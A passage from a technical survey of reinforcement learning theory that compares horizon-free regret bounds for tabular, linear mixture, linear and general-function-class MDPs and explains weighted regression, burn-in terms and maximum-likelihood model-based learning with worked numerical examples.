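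2. Since 2 min{x, y} = x + y − |x − y|, the expected fall is the sum over u of V⋆ₕ(s) − M + E|V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′) − V⋆ₕ(u)| − |V⋆ₕ(s) − V⋆ₕ(u)|.
3. None of these terms is negative. Rewards are non-negative, so V⋆ₕ(s) ≥ M. The distance from V⋆ₕ(s) to V⋆ₕ(u) is therefore at most V⋆ₕ(s) − M plus the distance from M to V⋆ₕ(u), and the latter is at most E|V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′) − V⋆ₕ(u)|.
4. The term with u = s is V⋆ₕ(s) − M + E|V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′) − V⋆ₕ(s)|. By the triangle inequality, this is at least E|V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′) − M|, the expected deviation at this step.

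The potential is zero at the end of the episode, so the deviations add up to at most Φ₁(s₁) ≤ 2S. In the corridor with H = 4, each of the three doors contributes about 0.205 under the best policy, for a total of 0.61. This is below the initial potential of about 4.1, which is in turn below 2S = 10.

A squared deviation capped at (5g)² is at most 5g times the deviation, so the clipped variances total at most 5g × 2S, which is 10/S when g = 1/S². Multiplying by the residual's extra factor of S gives a constant bound of 10 per episode. The residual therefore adds only a term of order √(SAK) to the regret, the same order as the rest.

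### Exploring only where the plan leads

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm pursues reward from the first episode, whereas the 2022 algorithm ignored reward during a long initial stage of collecting samples. The newer algorithm initially marks every state-action pair as unlearned and plans as if each unlearned pair had a value of 1, the maximum. The agent follows this plan unless it reaches an unlearned pair, in which case it explores for the rest of the episode.

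The agent might reach such a pair just before the episode ends, too late to collect much data. To prevent this, the algorithm divides the episode into m equal blocks, plans only for the first m − 1 and keeps the last for exploration. The horizon-truncation lemma limits what this costs. If f(t) is the best expected reward in t steps from a given state, then for t > S

f(t) ≤ (1 + S/(t − S)) f(t − 1).

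With S states, the last step adds at most a fraction S/t of the total value f(t). Under the best t-step policy, the gain at the start from having one more step is at most the expected gain at any later point, given the state the agent has reached and the steps it has left. Adding this up over all t points shows that t times the initial gain is at most the expected sum of the later gains. At any one state, the gains for different numbers of remaining steps add up to no more than the state's value at the first visit, which is at most f(t) on average. The sum over all S states is therefore at most S × f(t), so the initial gain is at most S × f(t)/t.

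The same argument applies to blocks, so giving up the last block costs at most a fraction S/m of the value. For S = 10, A = 5 and a million episodes, the algorithm sets m to about 179,000. The total loss is less than 60, compared with √(SAK) ≈ 7,100. In the corresponding lemma of Zhang and colleagues (2022), the probability of reaching a target could fall by a factor of S². That reduction was acceptable for collecting samples but would have been far too large for preserving reward.

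The algorithm explores much as the 2022 one does, collecting data on pairs with poorly known transitions before turning to the target. The target here is the pair that triggered the exploration, and it counts as learned after about 10,000 ln(1/δ) episodes of collecting data on it.

The burn-in term comes from the number of exploring episodes, each of which can lose up to 1 in reward. The set of well-known transitions can grow S²A times. Each time, before the set grows again, the proof allows on the order of S⁴A successful attempts to sample each of the SA state-action pairs, and it guarantees only about one success in S attempts. Multiplying these numbers gives S⁸A³. These worst cases may never occur together, so the true burn-in term could be much smaller.

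The formal theorem assumes known rewards, at least 200 states and eight actions, and a final block of at least 440S ln S steps. With the S, A and K above, episodes would have to be about 1.8 billion steps long. This length requirement is less restrictive than it looks, because in shorter episodes H is at most polynomial in S and K. MVP's log H is then at most a constant times the logarithms of S and K, which the new bound contains anyway.

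### The bounds side by side

The table compares results for tabular, time-homogeneous problems with a total reward of at most 1. It leaves out constants and logarithms, but the last column shows how each bound depends on H, including logarithmically.

| Result | Regret | Episodes for accuracy ε | Dependence on H |
|---|---|---|---|
| EULER (2019) | √(SAK) + S²AH² + S^1.5·A·H^2.5 | SA/ε² + (S²AH² + S^1.5·A·H^2.5)/ε | polynomial |
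| Trajectory synthesis (2020) | none | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | logarithmic |
| MVP (2020) | √(SAK) + S²A | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | logarithmic |
| Li and colleagues (2021) | none | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ | none |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | √(S⁹A³K) | S⁹A³/ε² | none |
| Li and Yang (2023) | none | S²A/ε² + S⁹A³/ε | none |
| Zhou and colleagues (2026) | √(SAK) + S⁸A³ | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | none |
| Contextual bandit lower bound | √(SAK) | SA/ε² | none |

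Both terms of the new PAC bound are smaller than those in Li and Yang's by a factor of S. However, the new bound's leading term is larger than its burn-in term only if the accuracy ε is below 1/(S⁷A²), which is four billionths for S = 10 and A = 5.

A regret bound becomes informative when it falls below K, and it starts to resemble the bandit benchmark when its leading term exceeds its burn-in term. The next table compares the bounds by the values of K at which these happen, for S = 10 and A = 5, again without constants or logarithms. These values of S and A are below the formal theorem's minimum, so the table illustrates only the orders of growth.

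| Bound | Burn-in term | Informative after | Leading term overtakes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit | none | 50 episodes | immediately |
| MVP | 500 | 690 | 5,000 |
| EULER, H = 1,000 | 5.5 billion | 5.5 billion | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| EULER, H = 1,000,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10³² |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | none | 125 billion | never matches √(SAK) |
| Zhou and colleagues (2026) | 12.5 billion | 12.5 billion | 3 × 10¹⁸ |

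An agent playing a million episodes per second would need about 99,000 years to play 3 × 10¹⁸ episodes. Although EULER's burn-in term contains powers of H, it is smaller than the new one for episodes of up to about 1,400 steps. With 200 states and eight actions, the minimum the formal theorem allows, the new burn-in term is about 10²¹ and the crossover is at about 10³⁹ episodes.

The published bound on exploring episodes also has large constants. With S = 10, A = 5 and a failure probability of 0.05, it falls below the total number of episodes, K, only once K reaches about 1.4 × 10²⁵.

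### What the logarithm costs

Zhou and colleagues give MVP's regret as √(SAK log H) + S²A log H. For a million-step episode, ln H is 13.8, so the logarithm multiplies the leading term by 3.7 and raises the burn-in term from 500 to about 6,900, still far below the new bound's 12.5 billion. By this calculation, the new bound becomes smaller than MVP's only after about 4 × 10¹⁷ episodes.

If episodes were extremely long, the new bound would become smaller than MVP's after fewer episodes. But even if the agent plays 20 billion episodes, enough for the new bound to be informative, H would need about seven million digits before MVP's bound became the larger one. For episodes of any realistic length, MVP still has the best guarantee until the number of episodes is astronomical. The 2026 theorem shows that, in the limit of many episodes, learning over long episodes is no harder than learning to make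 one-step decisions, apart from logarithms that don't involve H.

Posterior sampling also reaches the bandit's leading term, but its burn-in term grows with H. The agent starts with a probability distribution over possible models, updates it after each episode, draws one model from it at random and plays that model's best policy. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the regret, averaged over the initial distribution, by H√(SAK) + SAH(S + H) when returns can reach H. Dividing by H gives √(SAK) + S²A + SAH. For S = 10 and A = 5, the burn-in part is about 50,000 at H = 1,000 and 50 million at H = 1,000,000. It exceeds 12.5 billion only when H is above 250 million. However, the guarantee is weaker in that it holds on average over models, not for the worst one.

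### Is some burn-in unavoidable?

Nobody knows whether the burn-in term is unavoidable or only an artifact of the current proofs. If an algorithm could avoid it, tabular reinforcement learning would be no harder than a contextual bandit for any number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that one might instead prove a lower bound of order S^(1+α)A on the burn-in term, for some α > 0.

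The α matters because a lower bound of order SA would add nothing. With fewer than SA episodes, √(SAK) is larger than K, so the bandit benchmark already allows the agent to lose all the reward. If a burn-in of order S²A were unavoidable, then with S = 10 and A = 5, ignoring constants, an agent could lose nearly all the available reward for 500 episodes. The bandit benchmark allows a loss of only about 158 over those episodes, less than a third of the reward. Learning in an MDP would then be provably harder than in a contextual bandit, though only at the start. Unless H is so large that log H matters, the true burn-in cannot be much larger than S²A, because MVP already achieves that.

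A related setting has a similar gap. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) studies an agent that acts for T steps without starting over. The diameter of a problem is the expected number of steps the best policy needs to travel between the two states hardest to connect. For every algorithm there is a problem with a diameter of at most D in which the agent loses at least T/4 whenever T is at most DSA/32. Some burn-in is therefore unavoidable, even with prior knowledge of the problem. The paper's upper bound is larger by a factor of S. Its authors conjecture that this factor can be removed, but they expect removing it to be very difficult.

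For episodic problems, MVP's burn-in term is also larger than SA by a factor of S. A lower bound of order S^(1+α)A would not bring back a dependence on H. The extra episodes would probably be needed because an MDP has S²A transition probabilities to learn, whereas a contextual bandit has only SA average rewards.

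## Does the result survive when there are too many states to count?

All the bounds so far grow with the number of states. That is acceptable for a corridor with five states, but not for a robot that sees through a camera. A black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ values, so the robot will almost never see the same image twice. Its visit counts stay at 0 or 1, so MVP's bonus never shrinks, and √(SAK) exceeds K for any number of episodes the robot could play.

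When there are too many states to count, an agent can learn only if it can use what it observes in one state to learn about others. Theorists usually assume a linear structure with d parameters, and d replaces S and A in the bounds. The natural one-step benchmark is the linear bandit, in which an action's expected reward is a linear function of d known features. Its worst-case regret is of order d√K when there are infinitely many actions.

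### Known ingredients or known proportions

In a linear mixture MDP, the learner has d known models P₁, …, P_d, and the true dynamics are a weighted combination of them:

P(s′ | s, a) = θ₁P₁(s′ | s, a) + … + θ_d P_d(s′ | s, a).

Only the weights θ are unknown, and they are the same everywhere. In a corridor with a million rooms, for example, the agent might know which doors are correct but not how often they jam. Correct doors open with probability 0.9 in one known model and 0.5 in the other. If the true probability is 0.8, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Every door the agent tries, in any room, helps it estimate these two weights.

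A linear MDP has the unknown part in the other place:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a)μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a)μ_d(s′).

In a linear MDP, the learner knows the features φ(s, a) of every state and action, but not the functions μ₁, …, μ_d. The expected reward is also linear in φ. If the features are proportions that add up to 1, each μᵢ is an unknown distribution over next states, and the features are the known weights for mixing these distributions. In a linear mixture, the learner instead knows the transition models being mixed but not their weights.

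A linear mixture MDP has d unknown numbers in total, while a linear MDP has d for every state, so no learner can recover a linear MDP's full dynamics when the state space is huge. Both definitions are realizability assumptions.

### Regression instead of counting

In a linear mixture MDP, the average of any value function V over next states is also linear in the weights:

Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d, where xᵢ = Σ Pᵢ(s′ | s, a)V(s′).

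The learner knows the base models, so it can calculate every xᵢ before it takes the action and observes V(s′). Each step therefore gives one data point for a linear regression, with x as the predictor and V(s′) as the response. Suppose the agent is in the last room before the prize with two steps left. The predictors are 0.9 and 0.5, and the response is 1 if the door opens and 0 if it jams. The true average response is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8.

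A matrix replaces the visit counts:

Λ = λI + Σ xxᵀ/σ²,

where the sum runs over past observations, 1/σ² is the weight of each and λ is a small constant. The uncertainty of a new prediction is proportional to √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x), which is small if past predictors pointed in similar directions to x. If every x consisted of zeros and a single 1 that marked the current state-action pair, then with σ = 1 the diagonal of Λ would contain the visit counts and the uncertainty would be about 1/√n, as before.

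The sum of inverse counts has a counterpart too, the elliptical potential lemma. Adding an observation x with σ = 1 multiplies the determinant of Λ by 1 + xᵀΛ⁻¹x. If no x is longer than 1, n observations can multiply the determinant by at most (1 + n/(dλ))ᵈ in total. Since min{1, z} is at most 2 ln(1 + z), it follows that

Σ min{1, xᵀΛ⁻¹x} ≤ 2d ln(1 + n/(dλ)).

For d = 10 and λ = 1, the right-hand side is about 370 after a billion observations and about 510 after a trillion. It contains neither S nor A, and it depends on episode length only through the logarithm of n.

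### Why the observations need weights

Unweighted regression treats every response as equally noisy, and the resulting bounds grow polynomially with H. UCRL-VTR, an algorithm from 2020, uses unweighted regression and has regret of order d√(HK) when returns are at most 1.

Suppose a learner estimates a single number from 100 observations with variance 0.25 and 100 with variance 0.0025. A plain average has a standard error of 0.025. If the learner weights each observation by the inverse of its variance, the standard error falls to 0.005, because the precise observations then count more than the noisy ones. By the total-variance identity, long episodes contain many precise observations.

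Weighting also makes the Cauchy–Schwarz step work. If we multiply and divide each uncertainty by σ, then

Σ √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x) ≤ √(Σ σ²) × √(Σ (x/σ)ᵀΛ⁻¹(x/σ)).

The first sum is of order K by the total-variance argument, and the second is of order d by the elliptical potential lemma. The confidence set for θ has a radius of order √d, and multiplying the whole expression by this radius gives d√K.

This is difficult because the learner doesn't know the variances and needs a confidence set that shrinks as they do. Earlier methods did not provide such a set.

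### The first horizon-free bound for linear mixtures

*Improved Variance-Aware Confidence Sets for Linear Bandits and Linear Mixture MDP* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a one-dimensional bandit in which every predictor is 1/√K. The radius of the earlier confidence sets never falls below a constant, however small the noise, because the last term in Bernstein's inequality depends on the largest possible error rather than the variance. With K = 1,000,000 and a noise level of 0.001, these sets give a regret bound of about 1,000, while a bound that scaled with the variance would be about 1.4.

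Their algorithm eliminates candidate weights instead of fitting them by least squares. For the true weights θ, the prediction errors average out to zero, even when they are multiplied by factors chosen in advance. The algorithm therefore tests each candidate θ along a fine grid of directions μ, multiplying every error by x·μ and adding up the results. It discards the candidate if any sum exceeds a bound from a version of Bernstein's inequality. To keep the last term of that bound small, it repeats the test with the multipliers capped at 2, 1, 1/2 and so on.

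The resulting regret bound for linear mixture MDPs is of order d^4.5·√K + d⁹, and H appears only in logarithms. The large powers of d come mainly from a generalized potential lemma that contributes a factor of d⁴ instead of d. The algorithm is also impractical, because the number of test directions is exponential in d.

Kim, Yang and Jun (2021) showed in *Improved Regret Analysis for Variance-Adaptive Linear Bandits and Horizon-Free Linear Mixture MDPs* that nearly the same algorithm, which is still intractable, has a regret of only d√K + d². They count how often the squared uncertainty can exceed a threshold q, rather than adding up the uncertainties. For small q, this happens at most about d/q times, ignoring logarithms. An error of a given size is possible only where the uncertainty is above a matching threshold, so this count limits the number of errors of each size. Sorting errors by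 powers of two leaves only logarithmically many sizes to consider.

### Estimating the weights with more regressions

Zhou and Gu (2022), in *Computationally Efficient Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, reached the same bound with an efficient algorithm based on weighted least squares. After each episode, it chooses the θ that minimizes

λ‖θ‖² + Σ (θ·x − V(s′))²/σ̄²,

where σ̄² = max{v̂ + e, α², √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x)/√d}.

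v̂ is an estimate of the variance and e is an allowance for its error, so v̂ + e is at least the true variance with high probability. The floor α² stops any weight from becoming infinite. The third part reduces the weight of observations in directions where the learner has little data. Without it, one surprising response could pull the estimate far off, and the confidence set would have to be larger to allow for that. The third part also allows α to be tiny. An earlier method used the floor without the third part, and its confidence radius grew like 1/α. Increasing α would shrink the radius but enlarge another part of the regret bound, which grew like α√K.

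The variance of V(s′) is the average of V² minus the square of the average of V. The average of V² is linear in the same θ, so a second regression can estimate it. But the weights for this regression depend on the variance of V², which requires the average of V⁴. The algorithm continues through log₂(3KH) powers, each the square of the one before, and uses 1 as the variance for the highest power. For a thousand episodes of a million steps, there are about 32 powers. The algorithm computes the same sequence of powers that MVP uses only in its proof.

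Each step takes on the order of d² operations per regression, plus the time to calculate the predictors. Zhou and Gu assume that the learner can calculate these predictors quickly for any value function. This is a substantial assumption for the robot with the camera, which cannot add up values over 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ next images one by one.

They also prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least d√K/(16√3) on some linear mixture MDP once K is large enough, so the leading term is optimal up to logarithms. The algorithm need not be optimal for smaller classes, such as tabular problems. A tabular problem is a linear mixture with d = S²A, so for the original corridor the leading term has a factor of d = 50, whereas MVP's has a factor of √(SA) ≈ 3.2.

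### Less regret when there is less chance

Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, replaced K in the leading term with a measure of how random the problem is. Their bound is d√Var⋆ + d², where Var⋆ is the sum of the variances of V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′) over all the steps the agent takes. Var⋆ is zero if the dynamics are deterministic, and in the worst case the bound is again d√K + d². In the original corridor with H = 10, an agent that played the best policy for a million episodes would have √Var⋆ ≈ 18, compared with √K = 1,000.

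The algorithm no longer needs the ladder of powers. It sorts observations into layers by their uncertainty and weights them so that all weighted observations in a layer are equally uncertain. In the bandit version, it then uses the squared prediction errors in place of the unknown variances. Although a single squared error is a poor estimate of its variance, the weighted sum of squared errors over a layer is a good estimate of the corresponding sum of variances, and the confidence set requires only that sum.

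The table shows how the bounds for linear mixtures have improved. The last column gives the number of episodes after which each bound falls below K for d = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Result | Regret | Efficient | Informative after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL-VTR (2020) | d√(HK) | yes | 100,000 if H = 1,000; 100 million if H = 1,000,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2021) | d^4.5·√K + d⁹ | no | 2.6 billion |
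| Kim and colleagues (2021) | d√K + d² | no | 262 |
| Zhou and Gu (2022) | d√K + d² | yes | 262 |
| Zhao and colleagues (2023) | d√Var⋆ + d² | yes | 262 or fewer |

The first horizon-free bound was therefore only a theoretical advance. Its leading term is smaller than UCRL-VTR's only if H exceeds d⁷, which is ten million steps here.

### Linear MDPs need a different regression at every step

In a linear MDP, the average of a fixed value function V over next states is φ(s, a)·w, where w is a vector of d numbers that depend on V. A learner can estimate w by regression without knowing the full dynamics. But the optimal value function changes with the number of steps left, so an episode involves H different vectors w, whereas a linear mixture uses the same θ for every value function.

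All H regressions can use the same transitions, because the dynamics are time-homogeneous. But a transition may be very noisy for one value function and not at all for another, so each regression has its own weights and its own matrix Λ. The elliptical potential lemma requires all the uncertainties in a sum to come from one growing matrix, so it doesn't apply to a sum that switches between H matrices.

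Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, solve this in three steps. First, they give each transition a common variance, the largest that any of the value functions has there, so that one matrix covers all the regressions. This raises the total variance by a factor of at most 2(d + 1)² compared with using the single value function whose total is largest, because the variance is a linear function of a (d + 1) × (d + 1) matrix built from the features.

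That single total can still be very large, because the total-variance identity applies only when each step is paired with its own value function. Suppose a game has two ordinary states and a jackpot worth 1. Waiting leads to the jackpot with probability 0.001 and otherwise to either ordinary state with equal probability. The agent can also stop, which earns 1/2 in the first ordinary state and nothing in the second. With many steps left, the agent should wait, and both states are worth almost 1. On the last step, they are worth 1/2 and 0. If we use these last-step values to measure the variance at every step, each wait contributes about 1/16, and the total over about 1,000 waits is more than 60.

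The second step limits how quickly the value functions change. Let gₕ be the largest difference between V⋆ₕ and V⋆ₕ₊₁ in any state. These differences never grow as h decreases, because the Bellman equations only average and maximize them. In a tabular problem, they add up to at most S, since each state's value can fall by at most 1 over the episode. Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that in a linear MDP they add up to at most 2d. Since gₕ is no larger than any later difference, it is at most 2d/(H − h + 1). In the waiting game, the values change rapidly only near the end.

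Third, the proof splits the episode into its first half, the next quarter, the next eighth and so on. Each segment is followed by at least as many steps as it contains, so its length times the largest gₕ in it is at most 2d. The total variance of any of its value functions over the segment is then of order d per episode. There are only about log₂H segments, or 20 for a million steps.

The final regret bound is d^5.5·√K + d^6.5, with H appearing only in logarithms. For d = 10, it becomes informative after about 100 billion episodes. Earlier algorithms have a leading term of d√(HK) if every reward is at most 1/H, even when the dynamics change from step to step. Where both bounds apply, the new leading term is smaller only if H exceeds d⁹, which is a billion steps for d = 10. The new algorithm is also intractable because it checks candidate models against a grid of value functions whose size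 is exponential in d. The theorem shows that regret in linear MDPs need not grow polynomially with H, but it doesn't yet offer a better method for ordinary episode lengths.

### When an adversary chooses the rewards

Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Horizon-free Reinforcement Learning in Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs*, let an adversary choose a new reward function for every episode. The agent sees the whole function once the episode is over, and its regret compares it with the best fixed policy in hindsight. The bound is of order

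(d + ln(S²A))√K,

with an additional burn-in term of d². It requires the stricter cap of 1/H on every reward.

An agent facing an adversary must change its policy gradually, or the adversary could exploit its reactions. Ji and colleagues show that the usual method, which adjusts the policy according to estimated values, brings back a polynomial dependence on H. They instead adjust the occupancy measure, which gives the probability of being in state s at each step h, taking action a and moving to s′. A policy's expected return is linear in these probabilities. After each episode, the algorithm increases the probabilities of rewarding transitions, then finds the nearest occupancy measure that agrees with a plausible model.

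Any horizon-free bound here must depend on S, whatever the method. Suppose H/2 two-way choices in a tree lead to one of 2^(H/2) leaves, where the agent stays and collects up to 1/H per step. If the adversary sets the rewards of the leaves, the agent is choosing among N = 2^(H/2) options, and its worst-case regret is of order √(K ln N), which is of order √(HK). Ji and colleagues prove a lower bound that likewise grows with √H when the number of states is unlimited.

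With a trillion states and ten actions, ln(S²A) is only about 58. For the robot's images it is nearly 14,000, and the bound becomes informative only after about 190 million episodes. The algorithm would also have to store a probability for each of the H × S²A combinations, so in practice it still needs a small state space.

### Beyond linear models

*Horizon-Free and Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) extends weighted regression to any class of models that contains the true model. Each model gives a function f(s, a, V) that predicts the average of V over next states. The learner picks the f with the smallest weighted squared error, using the same kind of weights and ladder of powers as Zhou and Gu.

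Without a matrix, the learner needs another measure of uncertainty. For an input z = (s, a, V), the squared uncertainty is the largest value, over all pairs f₁ and f₂ in the class, of

(f₁(z) − f₂(z))² / [λ + Σ (f₁(zᵢ) − f₂(zᵢ))²/σᵢ²],

where the sum runs over past inputs. It is large if two functions can nearly agree on the past data and still disagree about z. The generalized eluder dimension, D, is the largest total that these squared uncertainties, each divided by σ² and capped at 1, can reach over any sequence of inputs. It plays the role of the elliptical potential lemma.

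If L is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate the class closely, the regret is of order

√(DLK) + DL.

For linear mixtures, D and L are both of order d, which again gives d√K + d². The full theorem is sharper because it multiplies K by the average optimal value. If the best policy earns only 0.01 per episode, the leading term is ten times smaller.

The algorithm is efficient if the learner can solve weighted least-squares problems over the class. For linear models, an exact formula gives the solution. For neural networks, Huang and colleagues suggest gradient-based training, which may not find the best fit that the theorem assumes. They tested the algorithm on RiverSwim with five states, 5,000 episodes, and episode lengths of 20 and 100 steps. It had lower regret than UCRL-VTR at both lengths, and removing the higher powers made it perform slightly worse. The experiment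 supports the use of weights, but a five-state problem cannot show how well the method works in a large state space.

### The best known bounds

*Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (February 2026) still names Zhou and Gu's algorithm as the near-optimal horizon-free method for linear mixtures. Its own improved bounds rely on a clear margin between the best action and the others, and still depend on H. The table lists the best horizon-free bound for each class, again omitting all logarithms except those of S and A.

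| Class | Regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture MDPs | d√Var⋆ + d², at most d√K + d² | efficient |
| Linear MDPs | d^5.5·√K + d^6.5 | intractable |
| Linear mixtures, adversarial rewards of at most 1/H | (d + ln(S²A))√K + d² | grows with S²AH |
| General model classes | √(DLK) + DL | efficient if weighted least squares is |

For linear MDPs, the leading term exceeds the linear bandit's by a factor of d^4.5, and it isn't known how much of that factor is necessary. All four bounds still contain log H. Zhou and colleagues removed this term for tabular problems in 2026, but their proof relies on rounding the value of every state and on a total deviation of at most 2S. Neither helps when S is too large to count.

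## Is it enough to fit a model by maximum likelihood and plan in it?

MVP needs a carefully built bonus, and the algorithms for linear mixtures estimate variances to weight their data. A simpler method, common in robotics and control, is to fit a model of the dynamics to all the data so far and plan in that model. The usual way to fit it is maximum likelihood, which picks the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability.

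Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Model-Based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* that fitting a model by maximum likelihood and planning in it, with optimism added, has a nearly horizon-free regret bound even for nonlinear models. The algorithm already existed, and they contributed a proof in which the errors don't accumulate over the episode.

### Keep every plausible model and play the most favourable

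The learner knows the rewards and the starting state, and has a class of N candidate models for the dynamics. Before each episode it does three things:

1. For every candidate P, it adds up ln P(s′ | s, a) over all the transitions observed so far. This sum is the model's log-likelihood.
2. It keeps every model whose log-likelihood is within β = 4 ln(KN/δ) of the highest.
3. Among all pairs of a policy and a kept model, it finds the pair with the highest value, and plays that policy for the whole episode.

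Suppose the learner in the corridor knows everything except which door is correct in each room and how often correct doors open. With two colours in three rooms and nine possible probabilities (0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9), it has 8 × 9 = 72 models. For K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, β is about 57. After 1,000 tries at correct doors, 800 of them successful, the true probability of 0.8 has a log-likelihood 26 higher than 0.7, 44 higher than 0.9 and 92 higher than 0.6. Only the last gap exceeds β, so the learner has dropped 0.6 but not 0.9, and it still plans as if correct doors opened 90% of the time. After 3,000 tries at the same success rate, the gaps for 0.7 and 0.9 are 77 and 133, and only 0.8 is left. The colours are easier to learn, because one passage through a red door rules out every model in which that door is wrong.

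This step assumes realizability, meaning that the true model P⋆ is one of the 72. If it is, it almost certainly stays on the list. For data from P⋆, the likelihood of any other model divided by that of P⋆ has an expected value of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds KN/δ with probability at most δ/(KN). Summing over N models and K episodes, the probability that any model's log-likelihood ever exceeds that of P⋆ by more than ln(KN/δ) is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the log-likelihood of P⋆ stays within β of the highest, and the value the learner finds in step 3 is at least the true optimum.

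The regret in an episode is then at most the value of the chosen policy in the chosen model minus its true value. The cap on returns keeps both between 0 and 1. (The learner can discard any candidate that predicts a larger value.)

### The likelihood limits all past errors at once

The proof measures a model's error at a state-action pair by the squared Hellinger distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state:

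h²(p, q) = 1 − Σ √(p(x)q(x)).

The squared Hellinger distance is 0 if the two distributions are equal and 1 if they don't overlap. For a door that opens 80% of the time and a model that predicts 70%, it is about 0.0067.

This distance goes well with likelihoods. If s′ follows P⋆, the average of √(P(s′)/P⋆(s′)) is exactly 1 − h², which is at most e^(−h²). Multiplying over all past observations and applying Markov's inequality again gives, with high probability,

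Σ h² ≤ ln(KN/δ) + ½ × (log-likelihood of P⋆ − log-likelihood of P).

For a model on the list, the bracket is at most β, so the right-hand side is at most 3 ln(KN/δ). Wang and colleagues use a general lemma with a constant of 22 instead of 3, which doesn't change the order of the bound.

The left-hand side sums the errors over every step of every past episode, yet the limit contains no factor of H. Each extra transition is another test of the same model, so a model that is wrong in places the agent often visits is removed from the list sooner. In the example, the limit is about 43, and a model with an opening probability of 0.7 can stay on the list for at most about 6,300 tries at a correct door, however the agent spreads them over episodes. As in trajectory synthesis, this relies on time-homogeneous dynamics. Without them, the logarithm would be H times as large.

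### When a wrong probability does little harm

Regret depends on errors in average values, not on errors in probabilities as such. To get from one to the other, the proof uses a lemma from Wang, Oertell and colleagues (2024), in *More Benefits of Being Distributional*. For two distributions f and g of a quantity between 0 and 1, let

D = Σ (f(y) − g(y))² / (f(y) + g(y)).

This is the triangular discrimination, which always lies between 2h² and 4h². The mean-difference lemma is

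|mean of f − mean of g| ≤ 4√(Var(f) × D) + 5D.

A model predicts that a fair coin will come up heads with probability 0.51, and that a coin with a 0.01 chance of heads will do so with probability 0.0121. D is about 0.0002 for both coins, so the two mistakes are about equally hard to detect from data. If heads is worth 1 and tails 0, the error in the mean is 0.01 for the fair coin but only 0.0021 for the other. A bound that used only the range of the outcomes would be √D ≈ 0.014 in both cases. The lemma's √(Var × D) is 0.007 for the fair coin and 0.0014 for the other, so it shrinks along with the error.

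The error in the mean depends on the values as much as on the probabilities. If the fair coin decides between futures worth 0.60 and 0.62, the same wrong prediction shifts the mean by only 0.0002. The term 5D is needed when, for example, a coin never comes up heads but the model gives heads a small probability q. The true variance is then zero, but the error in the mean is q, and D is also very nearly q.

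The proof, which *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also sets out, takes a few lines. For any constant c, the difference of the means is Σ (y − c)(f(y) − g(y)), because both distributions add up to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√(Σ (y − c)²(f(y) + g(y))) × √D.

If c is halfway between the means, the first sum is Var(f) + Var(g) plus half the squared difference of the means. When D is at most 1/2, moving the squared difference to the left-hand side bounds the difference of the means by 2√((Var(f) + Var(g))D). The same steps, with the squared distance from the mean of f in place of y, show that Var(g) is at most 3Var(f) + D, and substituting this removes Var(g) from the bound. When D is above 1/2, the bound holds automatically because 5D exceeds 1.

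An earlier paper, *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023), in effect took c = 0. Since y² ≤ y, this gives the bound √((mean of f + mean of g) × D), which is small when both means are close to zero, but not when the outcome is large and predictable.

In the reinforcement learning proof, f and g are the distributions of the next state's planned value under the true and the learned dynamics. Lumping together next states of equal value can only bring two distributions closer, so h² for the values is at most h² for the states. If v is the variance of the planned value under the true dynamics, the error at one step is at most 8√(v × h²) + 20h². MVP's proof had a similar term, √(v/n), with 1/n where h² stands now. Cauchy–Schwarz again separates the two factors:

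total error ≤ 8√(Σv × Σh²) + 20Σh².

Both sums run over the steps the agent actually took. The simulation lemma would average over all the states the policy might have visited, but the likelihood gives no direct information about that average, so the proof uses the actual trajectory and bounds the part due to chance separately.

### How often can a model that fits the past be wrong?

The likelihood limits the chosen model's errors in past episodes, but this does not yet bound the regret in episode k, which depends on the model's errors in that episode. A model might fit everything seen so far and still be badly wrong about the next state.

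The eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures how often this can happen. A state-action pair is a surprise at scale ε if some model in the class has errors that total at most ε over the pairs before it but an error above ε at the pair itself. The eluder dimension d is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is a surprise. Russo and Van Roy added up squared errors, while Wang and colleagues add up the errors themselves, which are squared Hellinger distances from the truth. Wang and colleagues' version of d is never larger than Russo and Van Roy's.

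In a tabular problem, a pair can be a surprise only once, because a model with a total error of at most ε on the earlier pairs has an error of at most ε on any of them that comes up again. So d is at most SA, which is 10 for the corridor. For the class of 72 models, d is at most 6, because the models all agree about the prize room and the outside.

Shared structure lowers d much further. If the learner in a corridor with a million rooms knows every correct colour but not how often correct doors open, then d = 1, because a model that is wrong about one correct door is equally wrong about all of them. At the other extreme, suppose there are 1,000 models, and each is right everywhere except at one door of its own. Trying all the other doors cannot rule out the model that is wrong at this one, so d is 1,000, although the logarithm of the number of models is only about 7. Wang and colleagues (2024)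 note that d can grow in proportion to the size of the class, and that methods of this kind are therefore not optimal for every class.

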